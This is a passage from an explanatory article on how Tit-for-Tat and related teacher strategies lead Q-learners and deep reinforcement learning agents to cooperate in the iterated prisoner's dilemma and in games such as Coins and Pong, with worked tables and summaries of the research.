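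A learner can use this only if its state includes the number of rounds left. A learner that sees only the previous round cannot tell when it is in the final round.

### How other fixed opponents compare

The next table gives the best replies to seven fixed opponents. The numbers are discount factors, and the last column applies to a learner patient enough to cooperate. Generous Tit-for-Tat forgives one defection in ten.

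| Fixed opponent | Best reply, Axelrod payoffs | Best reply, 4/3/1/0 payoffs | After defecting once by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | Always defect | Always defect | (never cooperates) |
| AllD | Always defect | Always defect | (never cooperates) |
| Random, half and half | Always defect | Always defect | (never cooperates) |
| Grim | Defect below 1/2, cooperate above | Defect below 1/3, cooperate above | Defect for ever |
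| Tit-for-Tat | Defect below 1/4, alternate up to 2/3, cooperate above | Defect below 1/3, cooperate above | Cooperate at once |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | Defect below 0.31, alternate up to 0.74, cooperate above | Defect below 0.37, cooperate above | Cooperate at once |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Always defect | Defect below 1/2, cooperate above | Defect once more, then cooperate |

AllC, AllD and the random player treat the learner very differently, but the best reply to each is always to defect, because their moves don't depend on the learner's and cooperating therefore gains nothing. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) gives a rule that covers these cases in the donation game, an additive prisoner's dilemma in which a player pays a cost to give the other a larger benefit. (The 4/3/1/0 payoffs are a donation game with a cost of 1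 and a benefit of 3, plus 1 point for everyone in every round.) The rule uses the difference between the opponent's probability of cooperating after the learner cooperates and its probability of cooperating after the learner defects. If this difference is larger than the ratio of cost to benefit, the best reply is always to cooperate, and if it is smaller, always to defect.

Discounting adds one factor to the rule. The learner should cooperate if

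*w* × (increase in the opponent's chance of cooperating) > cost/benefit.

For AllC, AllD and the random player, the increase is zero. For Generous Tit-for-Tat it is 1 minus the chance of forgiveness, which is why forgiveness raises the threshold in the table from 0.33 to 0.37. Forgiving one defection in three would raise the threshold to 1/2 under these payoffs and to 1 under Axelrod's, where one in three is the limit on generosity. Tit-for-Tat has an increase of 1, the largest possible, so in a game of this kind no opponent that reacts only to the learner's last move can make cooperation worthwhile for a learner too impatient to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat.

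Grim's advantage as a teacher is that, under the Axelrod payoffs, cooperating is the best reply to it from a discount factor of 1/2, instead of 2/3 for Tit-for-Tat. Grim never cooperates again after a defection, so alternating between defection and cooperation gains nothing, and only constant defection competes with cooperating. But after a single mistake, the best reply to Grim is to defect for the rest of the match. A learner that explores at random will soon make such a mistake and then be rewarded for defecting.

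The surprising result in the table is that under the Axelrod payoffs even a patient learner should always defect against win-stay, lose-shift, because that strategy is weak against deliberate defection. The totals are close, though. At a discount factor of 0.9, defecting earns 31.1 and cooperating earns 30. Usui and Ueda treat the cases where T + P is below and above 2R, but under the Axelrod payoffs the two are equal. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, the complete best reply for a learner patient enough to cooperate is to play win-stay, lose-shift itself.

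### Are two Tit-for-Tat players in equilibrium?

Two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate in every round. If the discount factor meets the condition for cooperation, neither can earn more by switching to another strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. This depends on the opening move. Two players who followed the same copying rule but opened with a defection would defect forever, and a patient player could do better by cooperating. Lesigang and colleagues therefore make the right opening move one of their conditions for an equilibrium when a strategy can settle into more than one pattern against itself.

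Game theorists also use a stricter standard called subgame-perfect equilibrium. A pair of strategies meets it if, according to *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, no player has an incentive to deviate after any previous history of play. This includes histories that the strategies themselves would never produce, such as those that follow a mistake. The standard is meant to rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

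After a defection, Tit-for-Tat is not the best reply to itself, because retaliating hurts the player who does it. With the Axelrod payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, if player A defects by accident and player B retaliates, the two then take turns defecting and B earns 26.3 points. B would earn 30 by letting the defection pass. The loss is larger after mutual defection, where a player who follows Tit-for-Tat defects forever and earns 10 points, while one who switches to steady cooperation earns 27.

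Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the exact conditions under which the pair passes. They start from a simple observation. If two histories leave the opponent playing in exactly the same way from then on, a player who is replying as well as possible must earn the same after both. Now compare a round of mutual cooperation with one in which the player cooperated and the opponent defected. An opponent using Tit-for-Tat will continue identically after either, since it looks only at the player's move. But if the player uses Tit-for-Tat too, the first history leads to R in every round and the second to T and S in turn. These have to be worth the same, which requires

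R/(1 − *w*) = (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²), or *w* = (T − R)/(R − S).

Comparing mutual defection with a round in which only the player defected gives a second requirement, *w* = (P − S)/(T − P). Under the Axelrod payoffs, the first equation requires a discount factor of 2/3 and the second requires 1/4, so two Tit-for-Tat players are never in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, both equations give 1/3. At that single value, every sequence of moves earns the same against Tit-for-Tat, so Tit-for-Tat is as good a reply as any other. The equal entries of 4.50 in the earlier table illustrate this.

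Kalai and colleagues call this equilibrium "in a sense, accidental". They proved that if at least one player looks only at the other's past moves, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in the discount factor is for both to defect in every round. Jones and Zhang likewise found that the Tit-for-Tat pair needs precise relationships among the payoffs and the discount factor, while a pair of Grim players does not.

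Usui and Ueda reached a similar conclusion by studying learning. They considered two players who take turns working out the best reply to each other's current strategy, and looked for strategies that are best replies to themselves after every possible outcome of the previous round. Of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, only AllD, Grim and win-stay, lose-shift met this condition over a range of discount factors. Grim needs *w* to be above (T − R)/(T − P). Win-stay, lose-shift needs T + P to be below 2R and *w* to be above (T − R)/(R − P). It can meet both requirements under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs but not under Axelrod's.

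Two Tit-for-Tat players are therefore in Nash equilibrium if they are patient, but not in subgame-perfect equilibrium. The distinction doesn't affect a learner who faces a fixed teacher, because the teacher retaliates whether or not retaliation benefits it, which makes its threat credible. A teacher that can also learn has the same reason as player B to stop retaliating.

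## How do simple learning algorithms fare against it?

Simple learning algorithms generally learn to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat if they remember their own last move, give enough weight to later payoffs, and sometimes try a move other than the one that currently looks best. An algorithm that lacks either of the first two mostly learns to defect, however long it trains.

### How Q-learning works

Most experiments of this kind use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner keeps a table of estimates, one for each move in each state, of the action values described in the previous section. After every round it corrects the estimate for the move it has just made:

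new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + *w* × best estimate in the next state)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far a single round shifts the estimate. The learner doesn't need to know the payoffs or the opponent's rule in advance. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes moves at random to explore.

Against Tit-for-Tat, the state is the learner's own last move, so the table has four entries. The example below uses the Axelrod payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, which means each new estimate replaces the old one. The learner has been cooperating, and all four estimates are 30, the value of cooperating forever. This is correct for cooperating after a cooperation but too high for the other three entries. In round 1 the learner defects at random. After that it always makes the move with the higher estimate and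 cooperates if the two are equal.

| Round | Own last move | Move now | Payoff | 0.9 × best estimate in next state | New estimate for this move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D (random) | 5 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| 2 | D | C | 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 3 | C | D | 5 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 27.0 | 28.0 |
| 5 | D | C | 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 6 | C | D | 5 | 25.9 | 30.9 |
| 7 | D | C | 0 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
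| 8 | C | D | 5 | 25.2 | 30.2 |
| 9 | D | D | 1 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| 10 | D | C | 0 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 11 | C | D | 5 | 24.5 | 29.5 |
| 12 | D | C | 0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

The first defection looks like a success because it pays 5 and the learner doesn't yet know that it leads to a bad state. The next rounds pay 0 or 1, which lowers the estimates for both moves after a defection. Those lower estimates reduce the estimate for defecting on a cooperating Tit-for-Tat only when the learner does so again, as in rounds 6, 8 and 11. By round 11 that estimate is below 30, and from round 13 the learner cooperates. Over the twelve rounds it earns 27 points, compared with 36 for steady cooperation.

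With a discount factor of 0, the fifth column would contain only zeros, and the learner would go on defecting.

A survey by Tillett, *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists the conditions under which Q-learning is certain to reach the correct values. The opponent's rule must not change, and the state must contain everything that affects what happens next. The learner must store its estimates in a table, keep trying every move in every state, and lower its learning rate suitably over time. Tit-for-Tat meets the first condition, and a learner that remembers its own last move meets the second.

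### An early test

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had a variety of Q-learners play against either Tit-for-Tat or another Q-learner. The learners did not know which opponent they faced, and they differed in three respects:

- **Memory.** According to Dollbo (2021), in *Mixed Memory Q-Learner*, they remembered one, two or three moves.
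- **Storage.** Some kept their estimates in a table. Others used a recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its output back into itself and so can in theory retain information from any number of rounds ago.
- **Exploration.** All explored by a rule that favours moves with higher estimates and becomes less random as a "temperature" falls, but some explored for longer than others.

Every learner learned to play optimally against Tit-for-Tat. The tables learned this much faster than the networks, according to Dollbo. The shortest memory was enough, as expected from the analysis in the previous section.

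The memory does have to include the learner's own last move, because Tit-for-Tat copies that move next. In Dollbo's experiments, the Q-learner's state consisted only of the opponent's recent moves, and Tit-for-Tat's last move shows what the learner did two rounds ago. If such a learner defects once and then cooperates, the defection earns 5 points. The punishment arrives in the next round, so the update lowers the estimate for cooperating instead of the one for defecting. Dollbo also built a learner that switched between memory lengths. It did better against some opponents but did not learn to cooperate with cooperative ones. The missing information and the short games of 200 rounds may both be reasons.

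### Leaders and followers

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2002) distinguishes followers, which adapt to the other player as if their own behaviour had no effect on that player, from leaders, which take the follower's adaptation into account. Q-learners are followers. The paper's two leaders, Bully and Godfather, are fixed strategies.

Bully makes the same move in every round, the one that earns it the most once the follower has adapted. Godfather generalises Tit-for-Tat. It looks for a pair of moves that gives each player more than its security level, which is the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Godfather opens with its half of the pair and keeps playing it as long as the opponent plays the other half. If the opponent makes a different move, Godfather holds the opponent to its security level or below in the next round. In the prisoner's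 dilemma the pair is mutual cooperation and the security level is P, so Godfather is exactly Tit-for-Tat.

Littman and Stone tested these leaders on two Q-learners. One had no memory and kept a single estimate for each move. The other used its own last move as the state. Both had a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and moved at random 10% of the time. Each pairing played 30,000 rounds, and they averaged the payoffs from the last 5,000 over 100 repetitions. They used four games in which mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. The second column gives the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for cooperating with a defector. When a leader plays a learner, the average shown is the leader's.

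| Game | T, S | Two learners with memory | Bully against learner with memory | Godfather against learner without memory | Godfather against learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| Assurance | 2, 0 | 1.66 | 2.85 | 1.39 | 2.81 |
| Chicken | 3.5, 1.5 | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| Deadlock | 0, 2 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's own average against Godfather is within 0.001 of the figure shown, because Tit-for-Tat finishes at most 5 points behind over the 5,000 rounds averaged.

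The learner with memory cooperates in half of its random exploratory moves, so it defects by chance in 5% of rounds. A player who cooperates except for these slips would give Tit-for-Tat an average of 2.9475, and the measured average was 2.947. Exploration therefore accounts for the whole shortfall from 3.

The learner without memory fails because it has only one state, so the formula's term for the future is the same after either move and cannot favour cooperation. The two estimates differ only in the current payoffs, and defecting has the higher payoff in any given round. Constant defection with 5% random cooperation would give an average of about 1.15. The actual average of 1.38, with large differences between runs, suggests that this learner sometimes cooperated for a while. Littman and Stone describe how that can happen in the game of chicken, where Q-learners cooperated, tried defecting,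 did well at first, then did worse and went back to cooperating. They then lost what they had learned and repeated the pattern, in cycles of a few dozen rounds.

Bully was a better leader than Godfather in chicken. It defected in every round, the learner gave way, and Bully earned 3.37 while the learner earned about 1.5. But two Bullies would defect against each other forever, while two Godfathers would cooperate. Littman and Stone suspect that some strategy could do better than Tit-for-Tat against the learner without memory, by teaching it to cooperate, exploiting it for a few rounds, and then starting again. Such a strategy would have to be designed around the details of the learning algorithm.

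A threat works only on a player who can understand it. Littman and Stone point out that a player may therefore gain by convincing a leader that it can't recognise the effects of its own actions, since the leader then has no reason to threaten it.

LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, use "leader" differently, to mean a player whose move the other sees before choosing its own. They ask whether two strategies in equilibrium when both players move at once remain so when one can see the other's move. Strategies that never randomise, such as Tit-for-Tat, always do, because the other player could already have worked out the move from the history. Generous Tit-for-Tat needs a separate check, because nobody can predict whether it will forgive a particular defection. They show that this check needs only four replies: always cooperating,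 always defecting, copying the leader's current move and doing the opposite. They also prove that the main classes of memory-one equilibria survive the change.

Under the Axelrod payoffs, a learner does better by cooperating with a teacher that forgives one defection in ten when the discount factor is at least 0.74. Seeing the teacher's move in advance does not change that threshold.

### Learners that assume a stationary opponent

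A learner without memory treats its opponent as stationary, meaning that the opponent's chance of cooperating does not depend on what the learner does. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, point out that any learner that makes this assumption must defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to every stationary opponent. Against Tit-for-Tat, it then earns 1 point a round, while always cooperating would earn 3.

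The same problem affects algorithms that minimise regret, a popular standard for learning in games. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best single move, repeated in every round, would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, which Powers and Shoham use, 100 rounds against Tit-for-Tat give these results:

| Learner | Tit-for-Tat's moves | Points earned | Best fixed move against those moves | Regret |
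|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100 cooperations | 300 | Defect, 400 points | 100 |
| Always defects | 1 cooperation, 99 defections | 103 | Defect, 103 points | 0 |

By this standard the defector played perfectly and the cooperator made a mistake in every round, although the cooperator earned almost three times as much. The calculation goes wrong because it holds Tit-for-Tat's moves fixed, when Tit-for-Tat would not have cooperated 100 times with a player who always defected. Powers and Shoham accept this assumption in games with many players, where one player's moves hardly affect the others, but consider it a serious problem in games with only a few.

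"Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory" proposes judging a learner against opponents whose moves depend on the last few rounds. Its algorithm, Manipulator, counts what the opponent does after each recent history and works out which repeating sequence of its own moves would earn the most. The guarantee of a near-best reply requires an opponent that reacts only to the learner's moves, as Tit-for-Tat does, or one that has some chance of making any move after any history, so it doesn't cover Grim.

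*How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) addresses the same problem for algorithms that choose among several strategies, or "experts". Earlier algorithms of this kind ended up not cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper's algorithm accounts for the long-term effect of a player's actions on the opponent and can induce cooperation.

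### How much exploration it takes

A learner finds out about retaliation only by defecting, and about the return to cooperation only by cooperating afterwards. Taiji and Ikegami show this in *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* with a learner that trains a recurrent neural network to predict the opponent's next move from the learner's past moves, rather than estimating the value of moves. It then calculates the predicted score of all 1,024 possible sequences of its next ten moves and takes its next move from the best one.

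The network learned Tit-for-Tat's rule perfectly from about ten supplied opening moves that mixed cooperation and defection, and the learner then cooperated for at least 100 rounds. Other openings worked too, with rare exceptions such as all cooperation or all defection, which show only half of the rule. Under the Axelrod payoffs, the best ten-move plan against Tit-for-Tat ends with a defection, but the learner never reaches that move because it makes a new plan every round.

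The same learner also learned to exploit Tit for Two Tats. After twenty opening moves, it cooperated three times and then settled into alternating between defection and cooperation, which Tit for Two Tats never punishes. It returned to full cooperation against an opponent that responded to a defection as Tit-for-Tat would a third of the time and as Tit for Two Tats would otherwise.

A Q-learner stuck in constant defection is further from steady cooperation. After one random cooperation it can collect 5 points in the next round by defecting, so it is likely to find alternation, worth 26.3 points at a discount factor of 0.9, before it finds steady cooperation. To move beyond alternation, it must happen to cooperate twice in a row. Its estimate for the second cooperation would then be 3 + 0.9 × 26.3 = 26.7, only 0.4 points more than for defecting. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs the difference is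 0.9 points.

Gaps this small matter for exploration rules that depend on the estimates. Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used such a rule for learners that faced several fixed opponents, including Tit-for-Tat. The rule makes the probability of each move proportional to e^(estimate/*t*), where the temperature *t* falls from 11 towards 1. Their payoffs were 5, 4, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. At a discount factor of 0.9, the correct estimate for cooperating with Tit-for-Tat is 5.3 points above the one for defecting, so a learner with correct estimates would defect in only 0.5% of rounds at a temperature of 1. Under the Axelrod payoffs the gap after a cooperation is 0.7, and the same learner would defect a third of the time despite its correct estimates.

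Tit-for-Tat's forgiveness helps a learner by letting it return to earlier situations and try them again. Usui and Ueda ran Q-learning against Grim, choosing the learner's moves at random during learning. The learner found the right strategy, but its estimates for rounds that follow a cooperation by Grim were wrong. Once a random defection had made Grim defect permanently, the learner couldn't return to those situations to correct its estimates.

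### Changing the rewards

Another way to help a learner is reward shaping, which adds artificial rewards during training. In a common form, the designer gives each state a score and, after every move, adds *w* times the next state's score and subtracts the current state's score. Over a whole game these additions cancel out except for the first state's score, so the best reply stays the same.

With the Axelrod payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the state after a cooperation has a score of 30 and the state after a defection 27.

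| Learner's last move | Move now | Payoff | Added reward | Shaped payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 5 | −5.7 | −0.7 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −2.7 | −1.7 |

The learner now incurs the loss from defecting in the same round, so even a myopic learner would learn to cooperate. However, the designer has to know the correct values of the two states, 30 and 27, beforehand, and less accurate scores would help less.

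In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) applied reward shaping to games between agents. In their preliminary experiments, shaped learners could both lead adaptive opponents, by encouraging them to cooperate stably, and follow fixed opponents, by learning a best reply. They report that better-known methods could do only one of these.

Vassiliades and colleagues replaced the payoffs with internal rewards that an evolutionary search had found to make two Q-learners cooperate. The values were 3.81, 1.76, −44.82 and −46.32 for T, R, P and S. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but any defection by the opponent now brings a large loss. By the condition in the previous section, cooperating is the best reply to Tit-for-Tat at any discount factor above about 0.043, instead of 2/3 under the Axelrod payoffs. Unlike the shaping in the table, replacing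 the payoffs changes the game the learner is solving and can change its best reply.

### When the opponent learns as well

Learning to play against another learner is much harder than learning to play against Tit-for-Tat, because the other learner's behaviour keeps changing. In Sandholm and Crites's study, the Q-learners all mastered Tit-for-Tat but had difficulty with one another. Those with longer memories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. Dollbo reports that a longer memory helped only slightly, and that pairs who remembered a single move cooperated more. In Littman and Stone's experiment, two learners that would each have cooperated with Tit-for-Tat averaged only 1.20 points against each other.

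Taiji and Ikegami trained two of their learners in advance to model each other as Tit-for-Tat players. The learners cooperated at first but defected more and more often, and after 210 rounds both defected permanently. A more sophisticated version, which predicted how the other player would model it, also ended in mutual defection. Each of these players predicted that the other would not retaliate for an occasional defection.

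*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners with optimistic starting estimates can learn to cooperate with each other by playing win-stay, lose-shift. In its experiments, with a discount factor of 0.6, no pair cooperated when the learners moved at random 20% of the time. Heavy exploration does not mislead a Q-learner in this way when it plays Tit-for-Tat, because random moves do not change Tit-for-Tat's rule. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also found that the exploration rate largely decides the outcome for two learners, and that training can take so long that a prisoner would need many lifetimes in prison to learn to cooperate.

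Meylahn and Janssen checked all 256 pairs of deterministic memory-one strategies, including pairs of different strategies, in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (2021). In the prisoner's dilemma, they found no resting points for two Q-learners beyond the three that Usui and Ueda had identified, in which both players use AllD, both use Grim, or both use win-stay, lose-shift. Two such learners therefore can't both settle on Tit-for-Tat.

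## Does the method work in games where cooperation is not a single move?

The method works in several small games, but only when the teacher can tell whether its partner is cooperating. Copying the other player's last move works in the prisoner's dilemma because every move there is either a cooperation or a defection. In a game of many small moves, such as steps across a board, a single step is neither, so copying it achieves nothing. A designer first has to construct a cooperative way of playing, a punishing one, and a test of which one the partner is using.

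*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) treats cooperation in such games as a property of a player's whole policy, the rule that gives their move in every situation. Cooperation is usually a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a measure, such as a policy's aggressiveness, and set two cut-offs. Policies below the lower one count as cooperating, policies above the higher one count as defecting, and some may fall in between.

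A common test is a game called Coins. In the version Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) used in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, a red player and a blue player move one step at a time on a 5 × 5 board, where a red or blue coin occasionally appears. A player who reaches a coin earns 1 point whatever its colour, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take only coins of their own colour, their combined score rises by 1 with each coin, whereas if both take every coin they can, it rises by 1 for about half the coins and falls by 1 for the rest, averaging zero.

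### Approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich, then at Facebook AI Research, wanted an agent that could play one long game with an unknown partner and keep the good properties of Tit-for-Tat. They called their strategy approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat. In a Markov game, the next situation depends only on the current one and the players' moves. The strategy is approximate because it uses neural networks in place of exact calculation. It works in four steps.

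1. Two copies of the agent train against each other twice. In one run each copy earns its own points, which produces a greedy policy. In the other each copy earns the sum of both players' points, which produces a cooperative policy.
2. In the real game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner's move differs from the one the cooperative policy would have made, the agent simulates the game many times from each of the two moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average points is what the partner gained by deviating.
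3. The agent keeps a running total of these gains and goes on cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
4. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent uses simulations to work out how many turns of greedy play would cost the partner more than it gained, by a chosen margin. It plays the greedy policy for that many turns, sets the total back to zero and returns to cooperation.

In the second step, the agent judges the partner's moves by what they earn the partner. There are often two equally short routes to a coin, and a partner who takes the other route gains nothing by it, so the estimated gain averages zero and the agent keeps cooperating. A high threshold makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its own estimates but lets more defection go unpunished. With a large margin, the agent punishes defection more heavily, but a false alarm does more harm.

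The ordinary prisoner's dilemma shows how the strategy differs from Tit-for-Tat. With the Axelrod payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of zero, a defection gains the partner 2 points. Under Tit-for-Tat, the partner has to accept the sucker's payoff for a round to restore cooperation, losing 3 points. The new strategy goes back to cooperating after a set time whatever the partner does, so the partner can defect during the punishment too and loses only R − P, or 2 points, a round. After discounting, one round of punishment takes away only 1.8 points, less than the defection gained, so the punishment has to last two rounds. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, one round is enough.

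The best reply is therefore to cooperate while the agent cooperates and to defect while it punishes. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove this for a partner who knows the strategy exactly, provided that mutual cooperation is worth enough more than mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, their condition is a discount factor above (T − R)/(T − P). Under the Axelrod payoffs this threshold is 1/2, the same as for Grim, compared with 2/3 for Tit-for-Tat. At a discount factor of 0.6, a partner does best against Tit-for-Tat by alternating between defection and cooperation, but a three-round punishment makes steady cooperation the best reply.

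This version is less defensive than Tit-for-Tat. With two-round punishments, a player who always defects exploits it in every third round and is 170 points ahead after 100 rounds, compared with 5 points against Tit-for-Tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that the agent could increase the margin after each punishment to limit the exploitation.

Their proof also assumes that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the points in the same way. If a game offers several ways of sharing the gains, the two players also have to agree on one.

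### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the strategy in Coins and in an altered version of Pong. In this version, a player who scores earns 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the two do best together by never scoring. Agents tried to score after greedy training, while after cooperative training they hit the ball gently back and forth.

The researchers compared four fixed players over 1,000 games per pairing. Self-match is a player's average score against a copy of itself. Safety is the player's score against the greedy policy, minus the greedy policy's score against itself. Incentive is how much more a partner scores against the player by using the cooperative policy instead of the greedy one.

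| Fixed player | Coins: self-match | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: self-match | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Always greedy | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

Approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat was the only one of the four that made cooperation the more rewarding choice for its partner. In Coins, a partner earned 65 points by cooperating with it and 32 by taking every coin. Against the player that always cooperates, the same two policies earned 68 and 109. Approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat had a safety score of −16 because it lost points by repeatedly returning to cooperation with a greedy partner.

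The Grim player switched permanently to greedy play as soon as its partner made a move that its own cooperative policy would not have made. Harmless differences between two cooperative policies triggered this switch, so the Grim player behaved almost exactly like the greedy player, even against a copy of itself.

The Pong result is much weaker. The incentive to cooperate is small, at 2.5 points. In the full tournament scores in the paper's appendix, the cooperative and greedy partners each get −4 points against approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat, which would mean there is no incentive at all.

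### The teacher experiment

Lerer and Peysakhovich then froze one player as a teacher and trained a new learner against it in Coins. The learner was a neural network that started with no skill and tried to maximise its own points.

| Frozen teacher | What the learner learned |
|---|---|
| Always cooperative | To exploit the teacher by taking every coin |
| Always greedy | To take every coin, but slowly |
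| Approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat | To cooperate |

Learning was slow against the greedy teacher because it reached the coins so quickly that a beginner rarely got any. With approximate Markov Tit-for-Tat as the teacher, both players scored more than in the greedy pairing, so a designer who cared only about the teacher's score would have had a reason to choose that teacher. The pattern matches a patient learner's best replies to AllC, AllD and Tit-for-Tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

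The teacher experiment succeeded in one small game, but an attempt to repeat it in Pong failed. The threat of greedy play deters only a learner that gives a lot of weight to later points, and the training algorithm used for Pong was unstable at the high discount factors this requires. The tiny incentive in the tournament may also have contributed.

Coins may also be an easier test than it seems. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that the current position in the coin game often reveals past moves, so even an agent without memory can retaliate. Lerer and Peysakhovich, by contrast, wrote that a player without memory cannot sustain cooperation in their games, because the current position contains nothing about the partner's past behaviour. Researchers still use the game, and *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) has a version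 with a 3 × 3 board, two coins at a time and episodes of 16 steps.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this kind of agent can only switch between full cooperation and full defection, when neither may be the right response to a partner who partly cooperates. Baumann proposes an agent that maximises its own payoff plus α times the partner's, where α runs from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation. The agent estimates the partner's α from the partner's moves or from its own payoffs, then adopts the same value, or a slightly higher one to give the partner the benefit of the doubt. Baumann did not test the idea, and notes that an agent that understands the game poorly could mistake cooperation for defection.

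A more practical limitation is that the original method needs both players' rewards during training. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its moves. It then estimates how good the outcome is for the partner by applying its own value estimates with the two players' moves swapped. The agent gets a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own value, and a punishing policy by subtracting it. The swap works only if both players have the same moves and the game has the same logic for each, although the size of their payoffs can differ.

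Morri and colleagues tested their method on the prisoner's dilemma, two other repeated games and a simplified clean-up game. They froze a trained agent and used it as a "cooperation teacher". A single agent that switched between the two policies led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting. The approach also worked when teacher and learner trained at the same time.

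### Punishing a learning rule

The teachers described so far respond to what a partner does in the current game. *Towards cooperation in learning games*, by Clifton and Riché, considers agents that keep learning after their owners deploy them. Its teacher, learning Tit-for-Tat, responds to how the partner learns. It cooperates with a partner that seems to be learning to maximise the two players' total payoff, and punishes any other partner.

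The agent can see the partner's moves but not its learning algorithm, so it has to infer the algorithm. It keeps two models of the partner. The cooperative model assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the players' total payoff by a particular method, with an unknown amount of random exploration. The flexible model is a network that learns to predict the partner's moves without that assumption. After each episode of 20 rounds, the agent tests statistically whether the cooperative model explains the recent moves clearly worse than the flexible one does. If so, it spends the next episode playing a policy trained to minimise the partner's payoff.

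An agent announces when it is punishing, and a partner that hears the announcement does not retaliate, which prevents a cycle of retaliation. This depends on honest announcements, since an agent could escape retaliation by announcing a punishment whenever it defected.

Clifton and Riché tested the method in Coins and in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. Two copies of the agent learned to cooperate in both games. An exploiter that simulated the agent's test and defected only when it expected to go undetected also learned to cooperate in both. In the long run, the exploiter seems to have learned to anticipate punishment.

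Over the first 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, however, an exploiter that knew how strict the test was averaged −0.98 a round, while its opponent, learning Tit-for-Tat, averaged −1.41. Mutual cooperation would have earned each of them −1. Making the test stricter had a drawback, because two agents that were quick to suspect defection averaged about −1.24 over the same period, compared with −1.11 for two cautious ones.

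Learning Tit-for-Tat punished an ordinary learner that maximised only its own payoff, but earned little itself. The timing of the punishment may explain why it was not a stronger deterrent. It began in the episode after the offence, but the learner's state held only the previous round's moves, so the learner could not connect the two. A Q-learner playing against ordinary Tit-for-Tat has the same problem if it doesn't remember its own last move.

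### Advantage Alignment

Training can also produce a reciprocal agent without separate cooperative and punishing policies. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, did this by changing one term in a standard reinforcement learning method. That method makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the move turned out better for the player than its average from that position. Duque and colleagues use this quantity instead:

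own advantage now + β × *w* × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (other player's advantage now)

Here *w* is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term, whose sign depends on how the game has gone so far for the learner and on how the current move affects the other player.

| Game so far, for the learner | Move that helps the other player | Move that hurts the other player |
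|---|---|---|
| Better than average | Becomes more likely | Becomes less likely |
| Worse than average | Becomes less likely | Becomes more likely |

A learner trained this way learns to help a partner that has treated it well and to hurt one that has not. The term comes from assuming that the other player favours moves with a high value for itself. The learner can then change the other player's behaviour by changing the reward that player gets for each move.

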